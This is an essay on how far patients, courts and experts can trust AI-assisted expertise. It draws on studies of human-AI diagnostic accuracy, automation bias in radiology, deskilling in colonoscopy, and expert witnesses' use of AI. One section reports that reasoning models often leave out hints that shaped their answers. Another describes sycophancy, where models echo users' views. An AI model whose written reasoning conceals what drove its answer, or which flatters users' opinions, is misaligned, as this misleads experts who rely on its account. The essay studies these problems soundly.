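
The same result is about forty times as likely to be wrong for the patients with symptoms. A radiologist can correct for this without knowing how the software works, as long as she knows how the developers tested it and why the patient came in.

An accurate system can still be dangerous if it answers the wrong question. Rich Caruana and colleagues described models, trained on hospital records, that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The prediction was accurate because doctors usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the models to decide whom to send home would have put those patients in danger. London proposes validating a system for the exact decision it will inform, which would have prevented the harm. But transparency can reveal problems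 that nobody had thought to test for. The researchers noticed this danger because a simpler model displayed the link with asthma as a rule they could read.

Like the reliabilists, Schmidt and colleagues would therefore doubt the AI's verdict on a patient outside the tested conditions, but the two sides disagree about ordinary patients. Reliabilists think a good record justifies believing the AI's verdict on these patients. Schmidt and colleagues deny that the doctor knows the verdict is correct, because from the doctor's point of view any output might be the faulty one. How much this matters in practice depends on whether the expert can recognise the exceptions. A radiologist who sees the implant, and knows that the test included hardly any, can warn the patient that the usual figure may not apply.

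It also doesn't follow that the more accurate party should always have the last word. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* points out that which party is more reliable can depend on the level at which they are compared. An AI could outperform doctors in general but not this doctor, or do better on most patients but not on people like this one. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) extends computational reliabilism to human-AI teams and counts evidence that a team does better than either member alone as one sign that its outputs are reliable. For a patient whose radiologist uses AI, the team's record is more relevant than that of the radiologist or the AI alone.

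### Human experts are opaque too

Like AI systems, radiologists cannot list every step that led them to see a tumour. Crooked Timber's *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (2026) observes that human minds are often opaque to one another, and sometimes to themselves, in Humphreys' sense. If opacity ruled out justified trust, patients could hardly be justified in trusting anyone.

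People's accounts of their own reasons can be wrong. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings, and the shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right. Nobody mentioned its position, and when asked about it, nearly all denied that it had made any difference. Experts may explain their judgments better than the shoppers did, because training gives them real reasons. Still, a radiologist who sincerely says that she judged a scan for herself may not know how much the AI's verdict influenced her.

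Expert intuition can be very good, even when the expert can't explain it. Gary Klein, a psychologist who studied firefighters, describes a lieutenant who ordered his crew out of a burning house just before the floor collapsed. The lieutenant couldn't say why at the time, but later worked out that the room had been too hot and the fire too quiet, because it was burning in the basement below. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgment. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), he and Klein agreed on when intuition deserves trust. The environment must contain regular cues to what will happen, and the expert must have had enough practice and feedback to learn them. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether their intuition is right, because people feel confident in unpredictable fields too.

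Radiologists are not an ideal case by this standard. Kahneman later noted that they get little information about the tumours they miss, whereas anaesthetists quickly see the effects of what they do. An image classifier trained on many thousands of scans with confirmed diagnoses may have had far more feedback than any radiologist. London adds in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* that clinicians routinely overestimate their own ability at such tasks and undervalue statistical methods that often outperform them.

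The comparison therefore removes one objection to opaque AI, but it also shows what evidence must support a good record. Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to the kinds of cases an expert has learned from, and both people and machines can err on other kinds. A radiologist who sees a strange scan can at least order another test or ask a colleague. A classifier may not flag a scan that is unlike its training examples unless its developers built in such a warning and tested it.

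### Do explanations help experts catch mistakes?

An explanation could give the radiologist something to check. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2026), in *Critical Engagement*, imagine a doctor who plans one treatment while a transparent AI recommends another. She sees that the recommendation depends partly on the patient's ethnicity, investigates, and discovers a genetic risk she had overlooked. If the AI had instead made a mistake about ethnicity, she could have spotted it. Lim and colleagues do not claim that transparency is necessary, and their argument covers only explanations that closely match how the system works. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can improve users' understanding of a system and make clinicians and AI more accurate together.

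An early large experiment had discouraging results. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested how well hospital clinicians in the United States diagnosed pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease from written cases with chest X-rays. According to MDedge, 226 of them saw the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw the predictions alone. The explanations highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the prediction. Clinicians were right 73 percent of the time without AI, and a standard AI with explanations raised that by 4.4 percentage points.

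The clinicians also saw predictions from deliberately biased models, and their accuracy fell 11.3 points below its starting level. With explanations it fell 9.1 points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Yet according to University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations explicitly showed that the AI was using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians were completing an online survey rather than treating patients, and highlighted images are only one kind of explanation, but the experiment tested the situation in which explanations should be most useful.

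Later research has produced similar results. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* concludes from this literature, including a 2025 study of glaucoma referrals, that almost every type of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to AI advice without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad. In one study, some participants shown an explanation that contradicted known medical facts decided that "the model must know something I don't". In experiments on skin disease by Xu and colleagues, explanations written by a language model made laypeople more prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence. Experienced doctors were better at resisting wrong advice.

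An explanation can lead an expert to agree with an AI more often while making her agreement weaker evidence that the AI is right. The radiologist described earlier rejected 40 percent of the AI's wrong answers (the catch rate, c) and 3 percent of its right ones (the false-override rate, f), so her endorsement raised the chance that an answer was right from 90 to about 94 percent. If persuasive explanations led her to reject only 20 percent of wrong answers and 1 percent of right ones, her endorsement would multiply the odds by 0.99/0.8, or about 1.24, instead of about 1.62. An endorsed answer would then be right only about 92 percent of the time, though she would probably feel better informed. An explanation makes her endorsement more valuable only if it raises this multiplier, (1 − f)/(1 − c).

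### What written reasoning reveals

Language models can explain their answers in ordinary sentences, which are much easier to follow than a highlighted image but may not describe what produced the answer. Researchers call written reasoning faithful to the extent that it describes what produced the answer. One test is to add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a professor favours answer D. If the model then switches to D, the hint presumably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

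In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), the AI company Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 model 39 percent. James Chua and Owain Evans used a different set of hints in 2025 and found that R1 acknowledged them 59 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Training models to reason therefore seems to have made their accounts more faithful, though still far from complete. Companies have since replaced these models, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. The rates also vary with the hint, and the method can detect only influences that researchers planted.

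People who use these systems often do not see the full reasoning. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* notes that companies may hide it, have a smaller model summarise it, or display only labels such as "analysing". A user may then be reading an inaccurate summary of reasoning that was itself incomplete.

Experts can still use unfaithful reasoning if they treat it as an argument to check. When a language model recommends a dose and shows the calculation, a doctor can confirm the patient's weight, look up the guideline and redo the sum. The doctor can then vouch for the dose even if the model arrived at it in some other way. If a model describes a spot on a scan as having an irregular edge, the radiologist can look at the edge. She cannot vouch in this way for a claim such as "the overall pattern suggests cancer", because it gives her nothing to check beyond the verdict.

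People may be impressed by the reasoning and skip the check. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* argues that displayed reasoning encourages deference partly by making a system seem humanlike, but that people must also believe the system knows more than they do, since they do not defer to everyone who can think. They may then assume that a model that is good at finding pneumonia is good at diagnosis in general. The paper relies on other people's studies and does not establish how often displayed reasoning causes experts to defer.

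The paper recommends discouraging people from asking models for reasons. That seems too broad for experts who can check those reasons. A doctor, for example, would have only a dose, without the calculation behind it. The advice is better for people who lack the time or skill to check, because the reasons are likely to make them more confident without helping them tell whether the answer is right.

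## Are experts more accurate with AI, and do they notice when it is wrong?

A radiologist who uses AI can be more accurate than she is alone but still less accurate than the AI alone. Researchers can compare an expert who has AI assistance with the same expert alone, with the AI alone, or with whichever of the two does better. The comparison with the expert alone matters most to a patient choosing between a radiologist who uses AI and one who doesn't. A hospital deciding whether radiologists should be able to overrule the software also needs the comparison with the AI alone.

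### Pairs usually beat the expert but not the AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in standard deviations, which reflect how widely scores spread around their average. People with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than the better of the two working alone. The combination scored 0.46 higher than people alone when people were better than the AI, but 0.54 lower than the AI alone when the AI was better.

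One experiment in the collection used the same set-up for several tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55 percent accurate, the AI was 73 percent accurate, and the two together were 69 percent accurate. When identifying birds, people were 81 percent accurate, the AI was 73 percent accurate, and the two together were 90 percent accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI's answer over their own.

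These experiments are now old, and many of the participants were students or online workers rather than experts, but trials of doctors using language models have had similar results. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, asked 50 doctors to work through difficult written cases, and let a randomly chosen group consult GPT-4 as well as the usual references. The median scores were 76 percent with GPT-4, 74 percent without it, and 92 percent for GPT-4 alone, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and diagnosis. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, AI did improve doctors' diagnoses, whether it gave the first opinion or the second, but the doctors and the AI together still did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

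In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors answered multiple-choice questions about skin disease, then saw the answer and sources from an AI system called CORA and could change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent, but the paper's counts imply that CORA was right 87.5 percent of the time. The doctors finished with the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases in which CORA was wrong and with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 cases in which it was right, so they were less accurate overall than CORA alone. CORA ran on a fairly weak model that a clinic could host itself. With GPT-5, it scored 93 percent on the larger question set from which the researchers took the study's questions, so doctors would have had even less room to improve on it.

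Some pairs of an expert and an AI are more accurate than either alone. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) analysed seven datasets in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then made a final decision.

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI scans | 76% | 80% | 77% |
| Heart tracings | 59% | 70% | 66% |
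| Bleeding risk in bowel videos | 73% | 83% | 78% |
| Inflammation in the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% |
| Activity of ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% |

AI made the clinicians more accurate in all seven sets. With its help, they outperformed the AI alone only in the three sets where they had been more accurate than the AI to begin with. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern. The researchers simulated the AI in five of the seven sets, including all four where the assisted clinicians did not outperform the AI alone.

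### When it pays to overrule the AI

If p is the probability that the AI is right, c the expert's catch rate and f her false-override rate, the pair's answer to a yes-or-no question is right with probability

p(1 − f) + (1 − p)c

The pair beats the AI alone if this is greater than p. Subtracting p from both sides leaves (1 − p)c > pf, which means that the expert corrects more answers than she spoils. Dividing both sides by f(1 − p) gives the break-even condition:

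c/f > p/(1 − p)

An expert improves on an AI's accuracy only if she is right more than half the time when she overrules it. An AI that is right 90 percent of the time gives nine right answers for every wrong one, so she has to be more than nine times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. If the AI is right 99 percent of the time, she has to be more than 99 times as likely. The radiologist in the earlier example rejects 40 percent of wrong answers and 3 percent of right ones, a ratio of about 13, which is enough at 90 percent but not at 99.

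Two of the sets Campagner and colleagues analysed fall on opposite sides of the line, although the AI was right about 80 percent of the time in both. The following figures come from their counts.

| | Knee MRI scans | Ulcerative colitis |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers that were right | 1,242 | 3,467 |
| AI answers that were wrong | 306 | 869 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 203 (c = 0.66) | 546 (c = 0.63) |
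| Right answers rejected | 249 (f = 0.20) | 360 (f = 0.10) |
| c/f | 3.3 | 6.1 |
| p/(1 − p) | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| Times the clinician was right to overrule | 45% | 60% |
| Accuracy of AI alone | 80.2% | 80.0% |
| Accuracy of clinicians with AI | 77.3% | 84.2% |

Campagner and colleagues describe the failures as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI erodes people's efforts to correct it. That doesn't fit the knee scans very well. The radiologists who read them caught slightly more of the AI's errors than the colitis specialists did, but they lost accuracy because they rejected twice as large a share of its right answers. In the 284 cases where a radiologist's first diagnosis was wrong and the AI's was right, the radiologist switched to the right answer only 46 times.

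The radiologists made the results worse on average, but their agreement with the AI was still informative. When they endorsed the AI's answer on a knee scan, it was right about 91 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for the AI's answers overall. Endorsed answers on ulcerative colitis were also right about 91 percent of the time. When radiologists overruled the AI on a knee scan, the AI was slightly more likely to be right than they were.

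Experts improve on an AI's accuracy only if they correct more errors than they introduce, which is hard when the AI is rarely wrong. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a trial of AI for diagnosing lung disease from tissue samples, the AI's displayed answer was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 readings. Pathologists who caught half of those errors would gain at most 60 correct diagnoses, and they would lose that gain if they also rejected 60 of the 5,144 right answers, or about 1.2 percent. Their margin is even smaller when there are more than two possible diagnoses, because they may reject a wrong answer and then choose another wrong one.

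The condition also treats all mistakes as equally bad. Missing a cancer is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary test, so a hospital might reasonably keep a radiologist who catches cancers that would otherwise be missed, even if this means more false alarms and a lower overall score.

### The Swedish mammography trial

In a Swedish trial, breast cancer screening with AI found more cancers than standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of the two.

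The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, and it also marked and scored suspicious areas. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that one radiologist read each mammogram with a score of 1 to 9 and two read each one with a score of 10. About 90 percent of mammograms had a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. Sixteen radiologists read the mammograms, and all but two had more than five years of experience, according to AJMC's *AI-Supported Mammography Caught More Cancers During Screening* (2026).

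Gommers and colleagues counted the cancers found at screening and the interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed after a clear screening result but before the next round or within two years. Screening with AI found 80.5 percent of all these cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without AI, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.031). Both groups correctly cleared 98.5 percent of women without cancer, so AI did not increase the rate of false alarms. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a 12 percent difference that was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from 35 percent fewer interval cancers to 18 percent more, so the trial met its goal of ruling out a 20 percent increase.

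Most of the improvement from 73.8 to 80.5 percent came from finding more cancers at screening. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, according to Sánchez. Even if the rate of interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, screening with AI would have found 6.4/(6.4 + 1.76), or 78 percent of the total. Some of the extra cancers might never have harmed anyone, and the trial did not measure either this overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. Reassuringly, the AI group's advantage held for invasive cancers, which have spread into surrounding tissue, but not for those that had stayed where they began.

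The trial shows that the arrangement worked as a whole, while radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 percent. It cannot show how well individual radiologists noticed the AI's errors, because the AI both determined how many radiologists read each mammogram and influenced what they looked at. Radiologists could have overlooked every cancer that the AI missed, and the programme might still have performed better overall if the AI drew their attention to enough others. When the AI gave a low score to a mammogram with cancer, only one radiologist read it, and the score may have reassured that radiologist. To estimate how often radiologists catch the AI's errors, researchers would need to record each radiologist's decisions on the mammograms that the AI got wrong.

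The trial also had no group screened by AI alone. In a *Lancet* news release that AJMC quotes, Gommers said that the results do not support replacing health care professionals, since at least one radiologist still has to read every mammogram. Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, did test AI alone. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that, compared with two radiologists, a radiologist plus AI found 4 percent more cancers and AI alone found 2 percent fewer. The radiologist therefore seems to add little to detection, but may do more to prevent false alarms. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, an AI working alone found more cancers than the first human reader (9.3 per 1,000 women against 7.5) but would have called back more women for further tests (6.5 percent against 5.5 percent).

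### What happens when the AI is wrong

Several researchers have tested whether experts notice AI errors by giving them wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

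| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong grade more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. These figures are poor estimates of what would happen in a hospital, because 30% of the suggestions in the main set were wrong, far more than in real systems, and no patient depended on the answers. The study also compared grades on different mammograms, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have graded the same ones without the suggestions.

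In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms unaided and then read the same mammograms six weeks later with a real AI system. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI missed. The readers typically found 71 percent of these cancers when working alone, but only 39 percent with AI. A hospital that relied on the unaided figure would therefore have greatly overestimated how well readers using the AI would catch its mistakes.

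On 14 normal mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked, the readers correctly cleared 39 percent with its help and 21 percent without it. The AI gave each mark a score, and low scores may have persuaded readers that there was little to worry about. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers saw something suspicious when they worked alone. Only two did after the AI had marked three areas with scores of 35, 35 and 10 percent.

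Experienced readers may be better at dismissing a false mark than at noticing a missing one. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging blood vessels in brain scans. On scans that the AI had wrongly marked, the share of readings in which inexperienced readers saw nothing unusual fell from 63 to 23 percent. For very experienced readers, it stayed at 63 percent. Experts can often see that a mark is wrong when they check the marked spot, but they have no particular spot to check when the AI misses an abnormality.

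Eye-tracking gives this explanation some support. Radiologists with AI spend more time on the areas it marks and less on the rest of the breast, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. That saves effort when the marks are in the right places. Taib and colleagues found that, with AI, readers' eyes settled slightly less often on the mammograms with missed cancers (0.44 times a second instead of 0.47), but such a small change can hardly explain the whole drop in detection.

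Language models can mislead doctors too. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 44 doctors in Pakistan to receive either ordinary suggestions from ChatGPT-4o or suggestions with deliberate errors in three of six written cases. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. They were free to ignore the suggestions, and about 70 percent consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician. Doctors given ordinary suggestions scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3 percent. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If all of that difference came from the three flawed cases, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower.

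Sánchez points out that this trial had no comparison group of untrained doctors, so the training may have helped without solving the problem. He also describes an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, supposedly from either an AI or a human expert, and did about equally badly either way. That makes it harder to blame automation bias on something peculiar to machines, since a radiologist may defer to a mistaken colleague just as readily. But a single AI system can advise far more radiologists than any colleague could.

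### Experts also neglect good advice

Like the knee radiologists who ignored the AI when it was right, radiologists in another experiment made too little use of AI predictions. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Combining human expertise with artificial intelligence*, varied whether professional radiologists saw the predictions and whether they saw patients' histories. The histories improved diagnosis, but the predictions did not consistently do so, because the radiologists gave them too little weight compared with their own readings.

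The radiologists also treated the AI's predictions as independent of what they had seen themselves. For example, if a radiologist and the AI both suspect cancer because of the same shadow, the AI's prediction adds less evidence than it seems to. A radiologist can therefore give the AI too much weight when it agrees with her and too little when it disagrees. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can overcome these mistakes, a hospital would usually do better to assign each case to either a radiologist or the AI than to a radiologist using AI.

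Medical Economics reports that about three quarters of studies on the subject have found that people distrust algorithmic advice and override it even after learning that it is more accurate than they are. The tendency is strongest among highly trained experts. This is compatible with the experiments on wrong advice, because a person can follow too many of an AI's mistakes and still reject too many of its correct answers. Telling experts to trust AI more would probably make them reject fewer correct answers but also catch fewer mistakes, and telling them to trust it less would probably have the opposite effects. Experts become more useful by getting better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

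How much experts defer also changes over time. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists who read more than 100,000 scans while a hospital system introduced AI for detecting blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30 percent of the clots the AI reported at first, and 12 percent by the second year. Some still rejected half, while others accepted nearly all.

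The fall could mean that the radiologists had learned to stop rejecting correct answers, or that they had stopped looking carefully. Agreement rates alone can't show which explanation is right. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found no change in patients' mortality, which is somewhat reassuring, but deaths are a crude way to detect missed or falsely diagnosed clots. A hospital would have to establish independently which of the disputed scans showed a clot.

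### Why mistakes are hard to spot

A language model's wrong answers often look exactly like its right ones. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, built a test of 6,000 factual questions that rewards a model for admitting that it doesn't know. The firm calculates how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it didn't answer correctly. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) put this rate at 51 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, down from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In November the firm reported 59 percent for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*.

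The 59 percent is a share of the questions the model did not answer correctly, not of all its answers. If a model answered 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, gave wrong answers to 59 percent of the other 300, and declined the rest, 177 of its 877 answers, or about 20 percent, would be wrong. A doctor could easily see which 123 questions it declined, but could find the 177 errors only by already knowing the right answer or checking.

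An AI's errors may also be harder to catch when they are rare. A pathologist using the lung system would see a wrong answer about once in 44 cases, and psychologists have found that people doing visual searches miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Experiments with many planted errors could therefore overstate how well experts would catch errors in practice. They could also understate it, since an expert who knows a system well may learn which kinds of cases it gets wrong.

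Experts and AI systems also tend to make mistakes on the same cases. The colorectal data that Campagner and colleagues analysed came from a real AI tool. Before seeing its answers, the endoscopists were right on 86 percent of the lesions the tool got right, but only 52 percent of those it got wrong. In the knee study, where the researchers simulated the AI, the figures were 77 and 73 percent. Experts may therefore find a simulated AI's mistakes easier to catch than a real one's.

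Experts who start with the right answer can abandon it when an AI cites evidence that seems to support a wrong one. Chanda and colleagues looked at the 48 cases in which a doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong. Doctors kept the right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of CORA's sources supported its answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and doctors who were already unsure may have been readier to see support in the sources. Still, a passage about the right disease can look like proof without establishing the answer, and the doctors often didn't notice when this happened.

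AI has helped more with mammograms than with difficult diagnoses, perhaps because its work on mammograms is easier to check. A radiologist needs only a few seconds to look at an area the AI has marked. Sánchez suggests that a doctor checking a language model's diagnosis may have to redo much of the reasoning. No trial has directly tested whether this explains the difference.

Doctors may do better if they are shown which AI answers to check. Qazi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Some also saw the model's accuracy on standard tests and a coloured rating of each suggestion, based on assessments by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. The ratings can help only with mistakes that the other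 models detect, and a doctor who relies on them may pay less attention to a wrong answer that all three models rate highly.

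## Can outsiders still tell who is competent, and do experts keep their skill?

Patients and jurors almost never know how often an expert catches an AI's mistakes. They have to judge competence from indirect evidence such as the expert's arguments, credentials, track record and interests, all of which Goldman listed in 2001. At that time this evidence was mostly about the expert alone, but when an expert uses AI, some of it is about the software.

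According to Bond Solon's *Expert Witness Survey 2025* (2025), 20 percent of 525 expert witnesses had used AI in that role, up from about 9 percent a year earlier. They used it mostly for research, but also to summarise documents, do calculations or improve their writing. A few had it draft paragraphs or turn a transcript into a basic report. The lawyers who instruct experts seem to use AI much more. Today's Wills and Probate's *AI now 'firmly mainstream' and used by 94% of lawyers* bases its figure on 543 legal professionals, but the figure comes from LexisNexis, which sells AI tools to lawyers.

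It isn't clear how commonly expert witnesses disclose their use of AI. Bond Solon, which trains them, did not ask about disclosure in its survey. One respondent's reports include a declaration that lists the uses and states that AI wrote none of the opinion. Another respondent puts the question and the date of the search in an appendix. England's Civil Justice Council recommended only in October 2026 that experts should have to declare AI use (Legal Futures, *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court*, 2026).

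### When anyone can write like an expert

Goldman already considered fluency a weak sign of competence, because a lawyer can coach a witness. Anyone can now get such coaching from a language model for almost nothing. *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI* (Rousse and Scapini, 2026) compares the technology to an elevator that takes novices past the years of practice that experts needed. It describes a construction manager with fifteen years' experience who refused to send an AI-drafted reply because "People will know I didn't write this."

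Laypeople may have trouble telling an expert's answer from an AI's. In 2023 Oded Nov and colleagues showed 392 people ten answers to patients' questions and told them that half came from ChatGPT and half from health care providers. The participants identified the source correctly about 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In a 2025 study by Shruthi Shekar and colleagues, 300 people could not reliably tell doctors' answers from an AI's, and they rated even inaccurate AI answers about as highly as the doctors'. Both studies used short replies to patients, and it might be easier to tell who wrote a long report on a collapsed building. But the participants were laypeople, as patients and jurors usually are.

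Good writing was never a fair test of competence, and AI can also help competent experts who write badly. One of Bond Solon's respondents, who has dyslexia, finds that AI makes it possible to submit more detailed reports. A polished report is therefore weaker evidence that its author is competent, and a clumsy one may be better evidence that its author didn't use AI than that its author is a poor expert. Live questioning should still be informative, because an engineer who doesn't understand her own report will struggle to answer an unexpected objection in the witness box, where she can't consult a chatbot.

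### Qualified and in practice, but out of practice

Credentials show what an expert could do when she earned them. To find out whether she can still do it, outsiders usually ask whether she still practises. *Groundbreaking research finds 31,000 expert witnesses working in UK* (Hilborne, 2026) reports that about 12 percent of the UK's expert witnesses do no other work. The Expert Witness Institute, which commissioned the research, thinks witnesses should keep up their professional work to stay current. In an older survey described in Counsel magazine, 80 percent of 109 experts agreed with a judge that medical experts still in practice were a "far more reliable source" of evidence.

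AI makes an expert's current practice weaker evidence of her unaided skill. An endoscopist, a doctor who examines the bowel with a camera, may see hundreds of patients a year. If software marks suspicious growths on her screen at every examination, she may hardly ever search without help. This need not worry a patient whose examination will also use the software, but it matters more if a court asks her whether another doctor, working without AI, should have noticed a growth. Her qualifications and current practice don't show that she could have found it herself.

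Specialist training for expert witnesses doesn't show how well they work without AI, so somebody has to test them without it. Hilborne reports that 41 percent of expert witnesses hold no expert-witness qualification, and the most popular courses cover report writing, legal rules and oral evidence.

### Whose track record?

A doctor's results with AI can be a poor guide to her results without it. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before they had AI that marks polyps, while they used it, and after they stopped. Polyps are growths in the bowel, some of which can turn into cancer. The seven less experienced endoscopists found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 31.9 percent of examinations before they had the AI, 39.5 percent with it and 36.3 percent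 afterwards. The patients they examined afterwards were older and had different complaints. After adjusting for such differences, the researchers found no significant improvement between the periods before and after AI use.

If one of these doctors applied for a job at a clinic without AI, her results from the second phase would probably make her look better than she would be there. They would be useful to a clinic with the same AI, as long as the manufacturer had not changed it since.

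An expert's record can improve even while she gets worse at her own part of the job. The radiologist in the earlier example caught 40 percent of the AI's errors and raised accuracy from 90 percent to 91.3 percent. Suppose a new version of the AI is right 95 percent of the time. She still rejects 3 percent of its right answers but now catches only 20 percent of its errors, perhaps because they are subtler or because she has stopped looking as hard. Together they are right 93.2 percent of the time (0.95 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.2), which is better than her old record but nearly 2 points worse than the new AI alone. An outsider would need to know which version she used and how accurate it was by itself to notice this.

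### Interests in the prompt and the tool

Outsiders who worry about an expert's interests usually ask who is paying, but AI lets other people's interests shape the expert's evidence in a way that is harder to see. One solicitor insisted on giving an expert witness an AI-generated draft report. Mr Justice Waksman, a High Court judge, called the solicitor's conduct "a gross breach of duty", according to the Law Society Gazette. Bond Solon asked the 525 experts whether they would accept such an instruction, and 14% said yes.

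If a solicitor's client blames a builder for a collapsed roof, a prompt that asks for a report on the builder's mistakes will probably produce a persuasive list of them. An honest expert may correct every error in that draft and still never consider whether a storm was to blame. People who read the finished report can't see that the prompt asked only about the builder's mistakes.

Experts can also bias the answer themselves, because language models tend to give answers that match the views users express. Researchers call this sycophancy. An expert who describes a case as she sees it may therefore get her own opinion back with better arguments and mistake this for confirmation. One of Bond Solon's respondents instead uses ChatGPT as "a debating board" to challenge their own opinions.

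The companies that make AI tools have interests too, and their choices affect every expert who uses the product. For example, someone has to decide how suspicious a spot must look before the software marks it. With a lower threshold, the software finds more dangerous growths, but doctors also remove more harmless ones. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review of AI in bowel cancer prevention, reports that polyp-detecting AI increased the removal of growths that were not precancerous by about 11 to 39 percent. This doesn't show that any company chose its threshold for profit, but a patient who asks whether her doctor earns more for each polyp won't learn who set the threshold or why.

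### Did Polish endoscopists lose their skill?

The best-known evidence that AI erodes experts' skill comes from four clinics in Poland that introduced polyp-detecting AI in late 2021. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) retrospectively compares 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all performed without AI. After the introduction, a randomised trial determined which days the AI was switched on. The 19 endoscopists averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

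Before they began using AI, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of examinations. Afterwards, the rate was 22.4 percent in the examinations they did without AI. The fall was 6 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. With AI, the rate was 25.3 percent, also lower than before, although that difference could be due to chance.

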